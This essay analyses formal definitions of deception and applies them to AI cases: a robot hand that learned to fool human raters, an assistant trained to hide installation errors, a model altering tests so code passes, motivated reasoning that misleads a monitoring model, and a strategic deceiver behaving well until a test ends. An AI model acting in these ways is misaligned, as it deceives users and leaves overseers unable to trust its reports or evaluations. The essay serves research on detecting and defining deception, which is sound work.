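In every case so far, S and T have been different agents, but people also talk about deceiving oneself. *Ethics and Self-Deception*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who believes he is the world's next Proust. The intention definition has trouble with self-deception, and also with an agent that avoids learning something so that it can mislead others while believing what it tells them.

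### When S and T are the same agent

If S and T are one agent, the second condition of the intention definition requires that agent to believe $\phi$, and the third requires it not to believe $\phi$. No agent can meet both conditions, so the definition rules out self-deception.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar difficulty, called the static paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that, on the traditional account, a self-deceiver must believe that something is false, because she is the deceiver, and also that it is true, because she is the deceived. This is strange but perhaps possible, since she might never put the two beliefs together. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires her both to have and to lack the same belief. Changing the third condition to "S believes that $\phi$ is false" wouldn't help, because under the behavioural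 test no agent can believe both $\phi$ and its negation.

There is also a dynamic paradox about intention. To carry out a plan to deceive herself, a person has to know what she is doing, but the plan seems bound to fail if she knows. The formal definition doesn't capture this problem, because its first condition is too easy to meet. With a single agent and a single decision, the agent only has to intend its own decision. If that decision is guaranteed, so is everything that follows from it, and any reference policy does just as well as the agent's own. So any agent that does better than its reference policy intends its own decision in at least some settings, whether or not it is fooling itself.

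The incentive definition excludes self-deception for a different reason. It requires that S would lose its influence over T's decision if T could see the truth, and an agent can't lose its influence over its own decision. A few philosophers would welcome these results, because they think self-deception is incoherent. Most think it happens and try to resolve the paradoxes, usually by dividing the self-deceiver into two parts.

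### Dividing the agent

One way is to treat the deceiver and the deceived as the same person at different times. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official destroys the records of her illegal conduct and forges evidence such as diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later, she relies on the forged evidence and sincerely believes that she wasn't involved. She deceives herself without ever holding contradictory beliefs at the same time.

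*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) shows how to draw such an agent as a graph. The official decides whether to forge the diary and, later, what to say. The graph has no arrow to the second decision from the first, or from what she knew when she made the first. The paper calls this forgetfulness and distinguishes it from absent-mindedness, in which an agent doesn't know whether it has already made a decision and so has to follow the same rule both times. An absent-minded official couldn't plan to fool her later self, because she wouldn't know whether she was the earlier self or the later one.

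A modeller can apply the intention definition by treating the earlier official as S and the later one as T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official was involved with probability 0.2. The earlier official's utility rises by 10 if the later one denies involvement, and forging the diary lowers it by 1. The later official wants only to testify accurately, and she believes what she reads.

| Earlier official's policy | Not involved | Involved | She expects |
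|---|---|---|---|
| Forge the diary if involved | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |
| Leave the diary alone | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Leave it alone, with a denial guaranteed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The guarantee matters only if she was involved, so in that case she intends the denial. The later official then falsely believes she wasn't involved, and the earlier one knows she was. All three conditions hold, so the earlier official deceives the later one.

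The plan can work even if the later official knows that she would have forged the diary if she had been involved. A clean diary then gives her no evidence either way, but she still denies involvement because it was already unlikely. If the probability of involvement were 0.6, she would admit it instead, and the plan could succeed only if she had also forgotten her policy. The dynamic paradox reappears in that case.

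Modelling a forgetful agent as a single agent causes problems for the incentive definition, which applies only to equilibria. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, Bob plays a coin-matching game in which he submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day, after forgetting what it was. If the two moves differ, he loses. The game has no Nash equilibrium if he chooses the two moves independently, even if he can randomise each one. It has one if he can randomise once at the start and follow the resulting plan.

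Dividing an agent into earlier and later selves doesn't cover every case of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a philosopher who convinces herself that her article is excellent while reading accurate criticisms of it in a rejection letter. Some philosophers therefore divide the mind into parts that exist at the same time. Amélie Rorty treats the deceiving part as almost an agent of its own, with beliefs, desires and intentions. Donald Davidson requires only a boundary between conflicting attitudes.

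In a causal game, Rorty's version would have two agents, with no arrow carrying what the first knows to the second. They could resemble the teams in Fox and colleagues' paper, whose members share a goal but communicate imperfectly. But if the two agents share a goal, it is hard to see why one would deceive the other. By the 2022 theorem about truthful policies, T does best when S is truthful, provided S affects T's utility only through T's decision. If S has the same utility, S does best by being truthful too. So either the agents must want different things or the false belief must be valuable in itself, as it was for the patient who took the dummy pill and might be for the philosopher, if it comforts her.

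A modeller could also explain almost any behaviour by inventing enough parts. Even philosophers who favour dividing the mind tend to agree that they should use only divisions they already need to explain other behaviour. A modeller using causal games could similarly count a part as an agent only if it passes the adaptability test that Kenton and others set for any agent.

Alfred Mele avoids dividing the agent by dropping the requirement that self-deception be intentional. On his account, Allison can deceive herself about her daughter's learning difficulties without ever believing that her daughter has them. Roughly, she deceives herself if her wish biases how she treats the evidence, the bias leads her to a false belief, and her evidence supports the opposite. He later added that she must consciously think there is a significant chance she is wrong, and must mistakenly regard her reasoning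 as sound. A formal version would need a standard for what the evidence supports, which neither formal definition of deception provides.

### The seller who doesn't test

An agent can also use its own ignorance to mislead somebody else. In an invented example, a product is defective with probability 0.3. The seller gains 1 from a sale but loses 5 for making a statement it doesn't believe. Testing is free and reveals any defect. The buyer buys whenever the seller tells her the product is safe.

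| Seller's policy | Sound product | Defective product | Seller expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and tell the truth | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Test and always say "safe" | 1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Don't test and say "safe" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The seller does best not to test the product. When it says "safe", it acts as it would if it had seen that the product was sound. If it had seen a defect, it would have said so, because the lie would cost more than the sale brings in. By the behavioural test, it therefore believes the product is safe. When the product is defective, the seller shares the buyer's false belief, so the third condition fails and the seller doesn't deceive her under the intention definition.

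In one way this is the ordinary verdict. Another encyclopedia entry, *Self-Deception*, lists as an apparent truth that "if I wholly believe what I'm telling you, it's not deception". But this seller avoided the test because knowing about a defect would have stopped it from calling the product safe. Ward and colleagues warned that a system might pass a test of honesty "by manipulating its own beliefs", and this seller does so. The AI that withholds a report unread is a different case, because it doesn't hold the false belief itself.

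The penalty for lying doesn't help the buyer here. Without it, the seller would get 1 either by not testing or by testing and always saying "safe". The penalty leads the seller to give up testing, and the buyer still hears that every product is safe.

The problem arises partly because the behavioural test treats belief as all or nothing. The seller is only 70% sure that the product is safe. If the penalty were 5 times its probability of a defect, saying "safe" without testing would incur a penalty of 1.5 and bring its payoff to −0.5, so it would do better to test and tell the truth. A seller that weighs evidence correctly couldn't avoid this penalty by choosing what to look at, because its probability of a defect would still average 0.3 afterwards, and always saying "safe" would still incur an average penalty of 1.5. But it could lower the penalty by interpreting every unclear result as good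 news.

### Judging the choice not to test

One possible repair is to judge the seller's whole policy, including its choice not to test. But the 2024 definition of intention covers only agents with a single decision, and the seller has two, whether to test and what to say. Ward and colleagues say that a single decision is enough to model the choice of a policy, but they leave agents with several decisions to future work.

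The simplest way to fit the seller into the definition is to treat the three policies in the table as options in one decision. If the reference policy is to test and tell the truth, the seller intends the sales of defective products, because guaranteeing those sales would raise the value of honesty from 0.7 to 1. But the third condition still fails, because the seller counts as believing that the product is safe. It could have kept its policy if it had seen that the product was sound, and it would have changed its policy if it had seen a defect.

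Dividing the seller by time, like the official, works better. The earlier seller decides whether to test the product, and the later one decides what to say. If the later seller's policy is fixed, the earlier one has only one decision, and it intends the sales of defective products for the same reason as before. It also doesn't believe that the product is safe. If it had already seen the product's condition, testing the product would have been pointless, so it would have skipped the test whether the product was safe or defective. Because it would act the same way in both cases, it has no belief about the product's safety under the behavioural test. All three conditions hold, so the earlier seller deceives the buyer three times in ten, although the later one is sincere.

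The repair therefore has to specify when S must lack the false belief. That time should be when S makes the choice we are judging, which may be well before S speaks.

This repair is too strict if finding out is unreasonably expensive. Suppose the test costs 100. The seller then has two reasons not to test: it saves that money, and it can sell defective products. If the graph has a variable for the cost, testing is as good for the seller as not testing only if both the saving and those sales are guaranteed. The seller therefore still intends the sales and counts as a deceiver, though nobody would expect it to spend 100 on testing something it sells for 1. As with silence, someone testing for deception has to make a judgement about duty, in this case about what the seller ought to have found out.

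Sometimes we can avoid this by looking at a different belief. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from a sound product and loses 4 from a defective one. An untested product is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 to her, so she buys only because she assumes that the seller has tested it. The seller knows that it hasn't. Admitting this would lose the sale, but if the sale were guaranteed, the seller could admit it and be no worse off. So the seller deceives her about the testing, whatever a test would have cost. But this works only if whoever is checking for deception thinks to check her belief about the testing. A seller could also run a useless test that every product passes, and then her belief that it had tested the product would be true.

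The incentive definition has no condition on S's beliefs, so S can't avoid meeting it by controlling what it believes. Suppose a less cautious buyer loses only 1 from a defective product. An untested product is worth 0.4 to her, so there is an equilibrium in which the seller never tests and she always buys. Testing and telling the truth would be worse for the seller and would change what she buys, but wouldn't influence her if she could see the product's condition herself. The seller therefore has an incentive to deceive her. If the seller had no way to test, nothing it said would be informative and she would buy regardless, so it would have no such incentive. The definition distinguishes chosen ignorance from unavoidable ignorance, although a seller whose test costs 100 still counts as having an incentive to deceive. The definition also doesn't apply when the cautious buyer wrongly trusts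 the seller, because that isn't an equilibrium.

### Motivated reasoning in language models

In some recent experiments, language models reason towards a conclusion that their training favours. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs and delayed payoffs, respectively. Each training set had 230 to 238 examples, and the model went through it ten times.

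They then gave each trained model a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to the behavior it had learned. For example, the constitution for the model trained on harmful requests included considering the user's intent and the possible risks. As training went on, the models followed these principles less and justified their answers with increasingly strained reasoning. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

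Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers rated 50 examples from one setting by hand. These ratings matched Gemini's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. But Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and report no error bars. In the four settings about choices, they also asked the model being trained for its own answer before it went through the principles, which may have encouraged it to rationalise. When they instead told it to follow the principles directly, it did so more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on.

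Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could faithfully record reasoning that is biased towards a conclusion. If it also believed that conclusion, it would be in the seller's position, and the third condition would fail. They also found that biased reasoning could mislead a small monitoring model, which sometimes approved violations that it caught when it saw only the answer.

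But the experiments don't show a model keeping itself ignorant to mislead somebody. The models had no information to avoid, because the principles were in the prompt. The rewards depended on what the model answered, not on whether anybody believed its reasons. The experiments also didn't test whether the models believed their answers followed the principles. One could test this by telling a model that its answer breaks them. Under the behavioural test, if it gave the same answer anyway, it would have no belief about the matter. The results are closer to Mele's biased treatment of evidence than to the seller's choice, though even his account requires a false belief.

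Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied motivated reasoning without reinforcement learning of their own. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. This label is rather broad, because deferring to an expert can be sensible and some of the hints were correct.

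They then trained classifiers on the models' internal activations, using only cases in which the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Before a model had written any reasoning, these classifiers predicted a switch about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it. At the end of the reasoning, classifiers could also identify the hinted answer more than 86% of the time in two of the three models. It isn't surprising that the models still represented the hint, since it was in the prompt. But the same method wouldn't expose the seller, because a seller that never tested has no hidden knowledge of a defect.

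An experiment on chosen ignorance would need to let a model decide whether to look something up before making a claim. Researchers could penalise it for claims that contradict what it has found, and see whether it stops looking. If it started looking again when they removed the penalty, that would be evidence that it had avoided the information because of what it might then have to say.

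## The robot hand that fools the camera, and deceiving without a model of the target's beliefs

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who watched clips of its attempts. The hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled people, although nothing suggests that the hand represented anybody's beliefs, whereas a seller who skips a test can plan around what the buyer believes.

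Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the training method. One neural network, the policy, controls the robot. Human raters compare pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which is better. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment of behaviour a reward $\hat{r}$ that accounts for the raters' choices. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

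$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}_1}{\exp \sum \hat{r}_1 + \exp \sum \hat{r}_2},$$

where each sum runs over one clip. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted reward. Raters judge less than 1% of what the robot does.

A robot can earn undeserved reward from this method in two ways. It can find behaviour that the predictor scores too highly but a rater would reject, or behaviour that raters themselves wrongly approve of. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training prevents the first. The hand did the second, so more comparisons would only have confirmed the mistake. The method also allows for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This doesn't help either, because random answers favour neither clip, while the camera's position biased raters towards hovering.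 OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

### Intending the rating but not the belief

In an invented version of the task, S is the hand and T is a rater who approves any clip that looks like a grasp. If S tries to grasp the object, it succeeds with probability 0.6, and otherwise T sees the object slip. If S hovers, it always appears to have grasped the object. S gets 1 if T approves, and the reference policy is to try to grasp.

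| Policy | Object S could grip | Object that would slip | S expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Try to grasp | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Try to grasp, with approval guaranteed after a slip | 1 | 1 | 1 |

S therefore intentionally causes T to approve when the object would have slipped. T has a false belief, because she acts as though she had seen the object in the hand and would have rejected the clip if she had seen the gap. The condition on S's own belief is harder to apply, because it concerns the result of an action S hasn't yet taken. We can ask instead how S would respond to a touch sensor. If S would hover regardless of the sensor's reading, it has no belief about whether it is holding the object, and all three conditions hold.

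The definition counts S as deceiving T in only 40% of trials, although T is wrong about the object in all of them. In the other 60%, she would also have approved an honest attempt, so S's hovering didn't change her decision. These trials are false negatives, because the grasp is fake whether or not she would have approved a real one.

This calculation doesn't depend on S having a model of T. S only has to gain from T's approval, and it can find what fools people by trial and error, without any theory of why it works. This is useful in a definition meant for safety. If deception required S to represent T's beliefs, a tester would have to judge the hand not deceptive until someone found such a representation in its network, even while raters kept approving an empty hand.

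It is a weakness if the definition is meant for assigning blame, since on the traditional account a deceiver intends the false belief itself. The definition also leaves out a difference that helps predict what a system will do next. If the camera moved, a hand that had only learned one successful pose would no longer fool anyone, while a hand that modelled what its raters could see might find a new pose. The second hand might also behave well whenever a rater could check.

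S can deceive T without a model of T, but only if T has beliefs. Suppose a program with a fixed rule replaces the rater and approves any clip in which the hand overlaps the object on screen. The program can't respond to the information that the hand is empty, so by the behavioural test it believes nothing and S can't deceive it. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* uses a broader definition, in which the receiver can be an evaluation system. It counts a model as deceptive if the model alters the tests for a coding task so that its code passes. Only the human rater ends up with a false belief, but a safety team would want to know about both kinds of failure.

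### The finished hand and the process that trained it

In the invented game, S's reward is T's approval, whereas in the real method it comes from the predictor. In a graph of a single episode, with the predictor already trained, an arrow runs from the hand's movement to the predicted reward, but a rater judges the clip too late to affect that reward. No path runs from her decision to the hand's utility, so by the graphical criterion the hand can't intend her decision. A graph of the whole training run does contain such a path, because her choices change the predictor, which changes the later rewards and so the policy.

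The behavioural version of intention gives the same split. Suppose we guarantee the trained hand a good rating. Its network is fixed, and it sees the scene but not the rating, so it keeps hovering. Because it doesn't adapt to the guarantee, it doesn't intend the rating under this definition.

Suppose the raters had approved everything equally throughout training. The method records such answers as an even split between the two clips, which the predictor fits best when $\hat{P}$ is ½. This requires both clips to have the same total reward. Hovering would then have earned no more than any other behaviour, and training would almost certainly have produced a different policy. If we treat the training process as the agent, it does adapt, so it intends the approval.

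The agents trained on CoinRun show the same difference. By the test that Ward and colleagues used, the agent that ran past the coin did not intend to get it, at least not as its only reason for running to the end. The training process did intend the agent to get the coin, because if the agent had received it at the start of every level, training would not have needed to teach it to run to the end. When an agent instead learned to follow the coin around the level, both the agent and the training process intended it to get the coin.

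Neither agent's network changed during these tests. The second agent "adapted" only in that its fixed network responded differently to a coin it could see in a different place. If the game had credited the agent with the coin invisibly while still showing one at the far end, the agent would presumably have run there anyway, and the test would have found no intention to get the coin. For a fixed network, the test's result therefore depends on whether the system can perceive the guarantee.

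Researchers could have tested the hand in a similar way by moving the camera, but OpenAI reports no such test. If the hand had moved to stay in the line of sight, that would have been evidence that it intended to look as though it was grasping. If it had stayed where it was, that would have shown it had only learned a position. Even a hand that followed the camera might not represent anything about what a viewer would conclude. Testing for that would require varying what the viewer knows, as Shkolnikov does in recent experiments with language models.

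Whether we should judge the training process or the finished policy depends on our purpose. The training process is the better choice for finding a remedy, and OpenAI did fix the problem by changing what the raters saw. To decide where the hand is safe to use, we need to know how the finished policy responds to new conditions. Neither seems a suitable target for blame. The engineers wanted a real grasp and were at worst careless about the camera.

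### A record made by coin flips

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that has no reasons for its actions. One coin flip decides whether it trades on inside information, and a second decides whether it tells its user that it did. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. Someone who saw only the record of such a case might think the system was hiding the trade, but it is just as likely to confess to a trade it never made.

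Under the behavioural version of intention, this system does not deceive, because no guarantee would change how the coins land, but under the version based on utility it may. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each insider trade earns a profit of 1, and that the user, T, trusts the system, S, and reverses any trade it reports. We can treat the trade as a chance event and the report as S's decision. Reporting by coin flip earns S 0.25 on average, and honest reporting earns it nothing. If T were certain to leave alone the trades that S now hides, honest reporting would also earn 0.25, so S counts as intending T to leave those trades alone. In these cases T falsely believes that there was no trade, and S has no belief about it, because the coin would land the same way with or without a trade. Under the definition, S therefore deceives T a quarter of the time.

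This false positive arises because we treated the profit as S's utility. The definition compares how well two policies do, but it doesn't require that S follow its policy because the policy does well. A tester therefore first has to establish that S is an agent that adapts. The two versions of intention disagree here because the coins don't follow a best policy; always denying the trade would bring 0.5.

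Coin-flipping doesn't meet the incentive definition. If T trusts the reports, coin-flipping isn't an equilibrium, because S could do better by always denying. If T ignores them, there can be an equilibrium, but then every way of reporting is equally good for S, so S has no incentive to influence her.

Functional definitions give mixed results. In a single hidden trade, T's response benefits S and is sensible given what she believes, so the first two conditions in the 2025 survey hold. The third compares her belief with the signaller's, and it is unclear what a pair of coins believes. The coins don't count as deceptive under the stricter test the survey uses to separate deception from hallucination, because a larger profit wouldn't make denial any more likely. They are an extreme case of what Hicks and colleagues call "bullshit", which the survey also discusses. This is output produced with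 no regard for the truth, and any benefit from it is accidental.

Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, intending both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. This definition excludes the coins, and also the robot hand unless someone can show that the hand intended to mislead. The objective may come from outside the system, but Shkolnikov warns against crediting a model with a strategy that its training or prompt supplied. Similarly, a person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener without having devised the deception.

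The comparison fits the hand less well than it fits a chatbot told to lie. The engineers supplied the reward, but they didn't script the trick, which the hand learned in training. If a strategy belonged to a system only when nothing outside had shaped it, no trained system would have strategies of its own, and people probably wouldn't either.

### Measuring how much the target overestimates

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, avoid the question of what S intends or represents by measuring T's error. They study training on human feedback when the human sees only part of what happens. Let $G(s)$ be the true value to her of a course of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value she expects it to have, given what she observed. Her overestimation error is

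$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big).$$

For a policy $\pi$, $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ is the average of this error, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good the policy looks to her. The policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) > \overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

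So S must both make T overestimate more and look better. If a real grasp is worth 1 to T, hovering is worth 0 but looks worth 1, while trying to grasp both is and looks worth 0.6 on average. Hovering is therefore deceptive inflation, and the definition counts T's error in every trial, including those where a real grasp would have worked.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the definition with an assistant that installs software. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 to the user. The assistant then tries to install a second package, CUDA, which works half the time. Success is worth another 10 to her, and failure is worth −5. The assistant can hide the error message after a failure, which in one of their experiments subtracts another 1. The user sees only a log, and if it doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

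After a hidden failure, she therefore estimates the value at ½(1) + ½(−5) = −2, when it is really −5. Half the time, she overestimates the value by 3.

| Policy | True value | How good it looks | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

With enough comparisons, ordinary training estimates how good each result looks to her, so it produces a system that hides errors. If she thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6, hiding errors would look worse to her than showing them, and training would produce a system that shows them.

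Lang and colleagues prove that when such training picks the wrong policy, the result must involve deceptive inflation or "overjustification". How good a policy looks equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. So if the chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is really worse, it must have raised the overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or lowered the underestimate, which is overjustification. Overjustification means putting too much effort into looking good, like a student who uses a whole meeting to prove how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

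One possible fix is to give the learning algorithm the human's exact beliefs on seeing each log, but in the example above, the assistant still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure, so the human's choices can't show whether she values success with errors hidden differently from success with errors visible. As a result, the algorithm can overvalue success with errors hidden. In three other experiments, the fix led to the best policy, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these results to luck.

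### What the measure of inflation misses

Deceptive inflation covers only errors that make a system look better than it is. A system that hides its abilities also misleads people, but it doesn't meet the definition because it makes them underestimate it. To apply the definition, a tester also has to know the true value of what happened, which the raters of the robot hand couldn't see.

The definition also classifies the weak defender in the attack game as not deceptive. Lang and colleagues show that a human who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly would be right on average about its value. T expects 0.9 from a signaller that always defends and gets 0.9, whereas she would expect 1 from an honest signaller. Someone who thinks that a target with correct odds can still be deceived will therefore count this as a false negative.

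A different problem is that the formula doesn't connect S's policy to its good appearance. Lang and colleagues explain deceptive inflation as misleading people *in order to* look better, but the two inequalities only require S to mislead people and look better. We can apply them to the coin-flip system by treating its report as what T observes, although Lang and colleagues leave an AI's own reports out of their model. Suppose an insider trade is worth −1 to T and no trade is worth 0. An honest reporter looks worth −0.5 on average. The system with fair coins does too, because it denies real trades as often as it reports nonexistent ones. But if the reporting coin comes up "deny" 90% of the time, the system meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it looks worth −0.1 on average and T overestimates it in 45% of cases.

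Shkolnikov argues that biasing the coins doesn't make the system deceitful. This seems right if the bias is a manufacturing defect. It is less clear if somebody tried many coins and kept the ones that users rated highest. If every coin had been guaranteed approval, this process would not have favored the biased ones, so it intends the approval in the same way as the process that trained the hand.

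The table below compares the verdicts. In the first column of verdicts, approval or profit counts as the system's utility. The next two columns use behavioural intention instead.

| Case | Intention judged from utility | Finished system's behaviour | Training process's behaviour | Deceptive inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering hand | Deception | Not deception | Deception | Deception |
| Fair coins | Deception | Not deception | No training | Not deception |
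| Coin biased by a defect | Deception | Not deception | No training | Deception |
| Biased coin selected for its ratings | Deception | Not deception | Deception | Deception |

Judging the training process gives the most plausible verdicts here. It is also the most expensive test, because it requires repeating the training under different conditions, which for a large model may cost far more than checking the finished system.

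### Two harmless changes that add up to a fake grasp

Training consists of many small changes, and a check of each one separately can miss their combined effect. The program by Sahbane and colleagues compares each new policy with the last one that passed. In an invented extension of the hand's task, jerky movement causes wear that lowers the utility of both S and T by 0.4, and T can see when it happens.

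| Policy | S expects | How good it looks to T | T's average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp, smoothly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hover, jerkily | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hover, smoothly | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A direct change from the first policy to the third counts as deception under the intention definition and as deceptive inflation. Suppose instead that the hand first learns to hover jerkily. S gains nothing from this, so by the minimality rule S intends nothing, and the hand looks no better to T, so there is no inflation. When the hand then learns to move smoothly, T already approves of it, so S's only reason for the change is to avoid the wear, and T's overestimate doesn't grow. Neither definition counts either change as deception, even though the hand ends up faking every grasp.

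Since the first change brings no gain, training would make it only by chance. A tester can rule out this route by always comparing new policies with the original honest one. But the original policy doesn't specify honest behaviour for tasks the system learns later, so someone would have to add an honest policy for each new task.

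## Language models put to the tests

Researchers can tell a language model, unlike a robot hand, something like "you will get a good rating whatever you do." They add the sentence to the prompt, the text the model responds to, and see whether its reply changes. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, in their 2024 paper on intention.

### Three demonstrations on GPT-4

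The method applies the behavioural definition of intention, under which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome makes it change its policy. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 a scenario, added a sentence that seemed to guarantee an outcome, and counted the policy as changed if the reply's meaning changed.

In one scenario, a user thought she was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told her to call emergency services and not to treat herself. When she added that an ambulance was already on the way, it told her to chew an aspirin unless she was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended her to seek medical help.

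In another experiment, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and invited a guess. If the user suggested a banana unprompted, GPT-4 agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. In a second version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and they asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it needed "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. By the test, GPT-4 intended the intermediate step as well as the goal.

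In the last, less successful demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. It refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis didn't know that the pedestrian he ran over was his uncle. In that case, GPT-4 didn't intend to teach anyone about explosives, and the test is wrong. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, but the new sentence made it give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. They say the test may then be right.

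The second reading supports the test only weakly. If GPT-4 translated the text to be helpful, what the user learned could have been a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. The proof that the behavioural and utility-based definitions agree assumes that the agent's goals stay the same when an outcome is guaranteed. If the added sentence changed GPT-4's goals, we can infer little from its refusal about why it translated the text before.

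### Why editing a prompt is a poor intervention

In a causal graph of a conversation, the prompt comes first, then GPT-4's message, then the user's response. To guarantee that response, a researcher would have to fix the last variable, whereas editing the prompt changes the first. The edit may lead GPT-4 to expect the response, but it also changes the topic, the tone and what GPT-4 can infer about the user.

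A different reply doesn't prove that GPT-4 changed its policy, either. Like the agents trained on CoinRun, it may have applied one fixed rule to different inputs. A program that translates anything unless the user mentions C-4 in English would give the same pair of responses as GPT-4, and under the test it would count as wanting people to know how to make explosives.

A control would help to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the wording. The user could say "I don't know how to make C-4", which names the explosive but guarantees nothing. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name probably caused the refusal. For the heart attack, the user could say that a neighbour was on the way. If GPT-4 still told the user to call an ambulance, we could be more confident that the ambulance made the difference. The banana game already has a control, because the apple in the breakfast conversation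 changed what the user said without producing the word GPT-4 was meant to elicit. It therefore provides the best evidence of intention, although GPT-4 had that goal only because the researchers gave it one.

Ward and colleagues argue that the test suits GPT-4 because the model adapts fairly reliably across many tasks, as a nearly optimal agent would. They also say it is unclear how closely language models fit that description.

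### What it takes to ascribe a belief

The intention definition of deception also requires that S not share T's false belief, so a tester has to find out what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) met this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* when they looked for examples to test deception detectors on. A detector might classify a model's internal activity as honest or deceptive, but researchers can check it only with conversations they can confidently label.

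They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This resembles the behavioural test in the formal definition, and it has the same weakness when we don't know what the agent wants. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and work out from its actions what it believes. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

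A chatbot also produces only text, so there may be no action to compare with its words. A model that uses tools provides better evidence. If it tells a user that it has deleted a file and then keeps reading from that file, its actions contradict its claim.

To apply the formal test of belief, we need to know what the model would do if it observed that a proposition was true, or that it was false. We can state the proposition in the prompt, but this may change the model's beliefs or make it play a part. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make it abandon the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than just making it follow an instruction.

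If they are right, Gemini shares the user's false belief when it says it is Qwen, so it isn't deceiving the user. A tester who had found in another conversation that Gemini knows its own name would wrongly call this a lie.

### Reflexes and role-play

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also distinguish strategic deception from reflexes, using a scheme from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its appearance alone. An opossum instinctively plays dead when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe, and only behaviour like hers counts as strategic.

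It can be hard to tell a reflex from a strategy. A dog whines at the door, its owner lets it out because she thinks it needs the toilet, and it runs off to play. The dog may have planned to fool her, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when she is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

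Under the intention definition, by contrast, the dog can deceive its owner even if it has no idea what she thinks, just as the robot hand can deceive its raters.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda use a narrower category for a practical reason. A developer can measure a habit such as flattering users and train the model out of it, but a model that deceives strategically might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Researchers therefore can't rely on examples of habits to test whether a detector would catch such a model.

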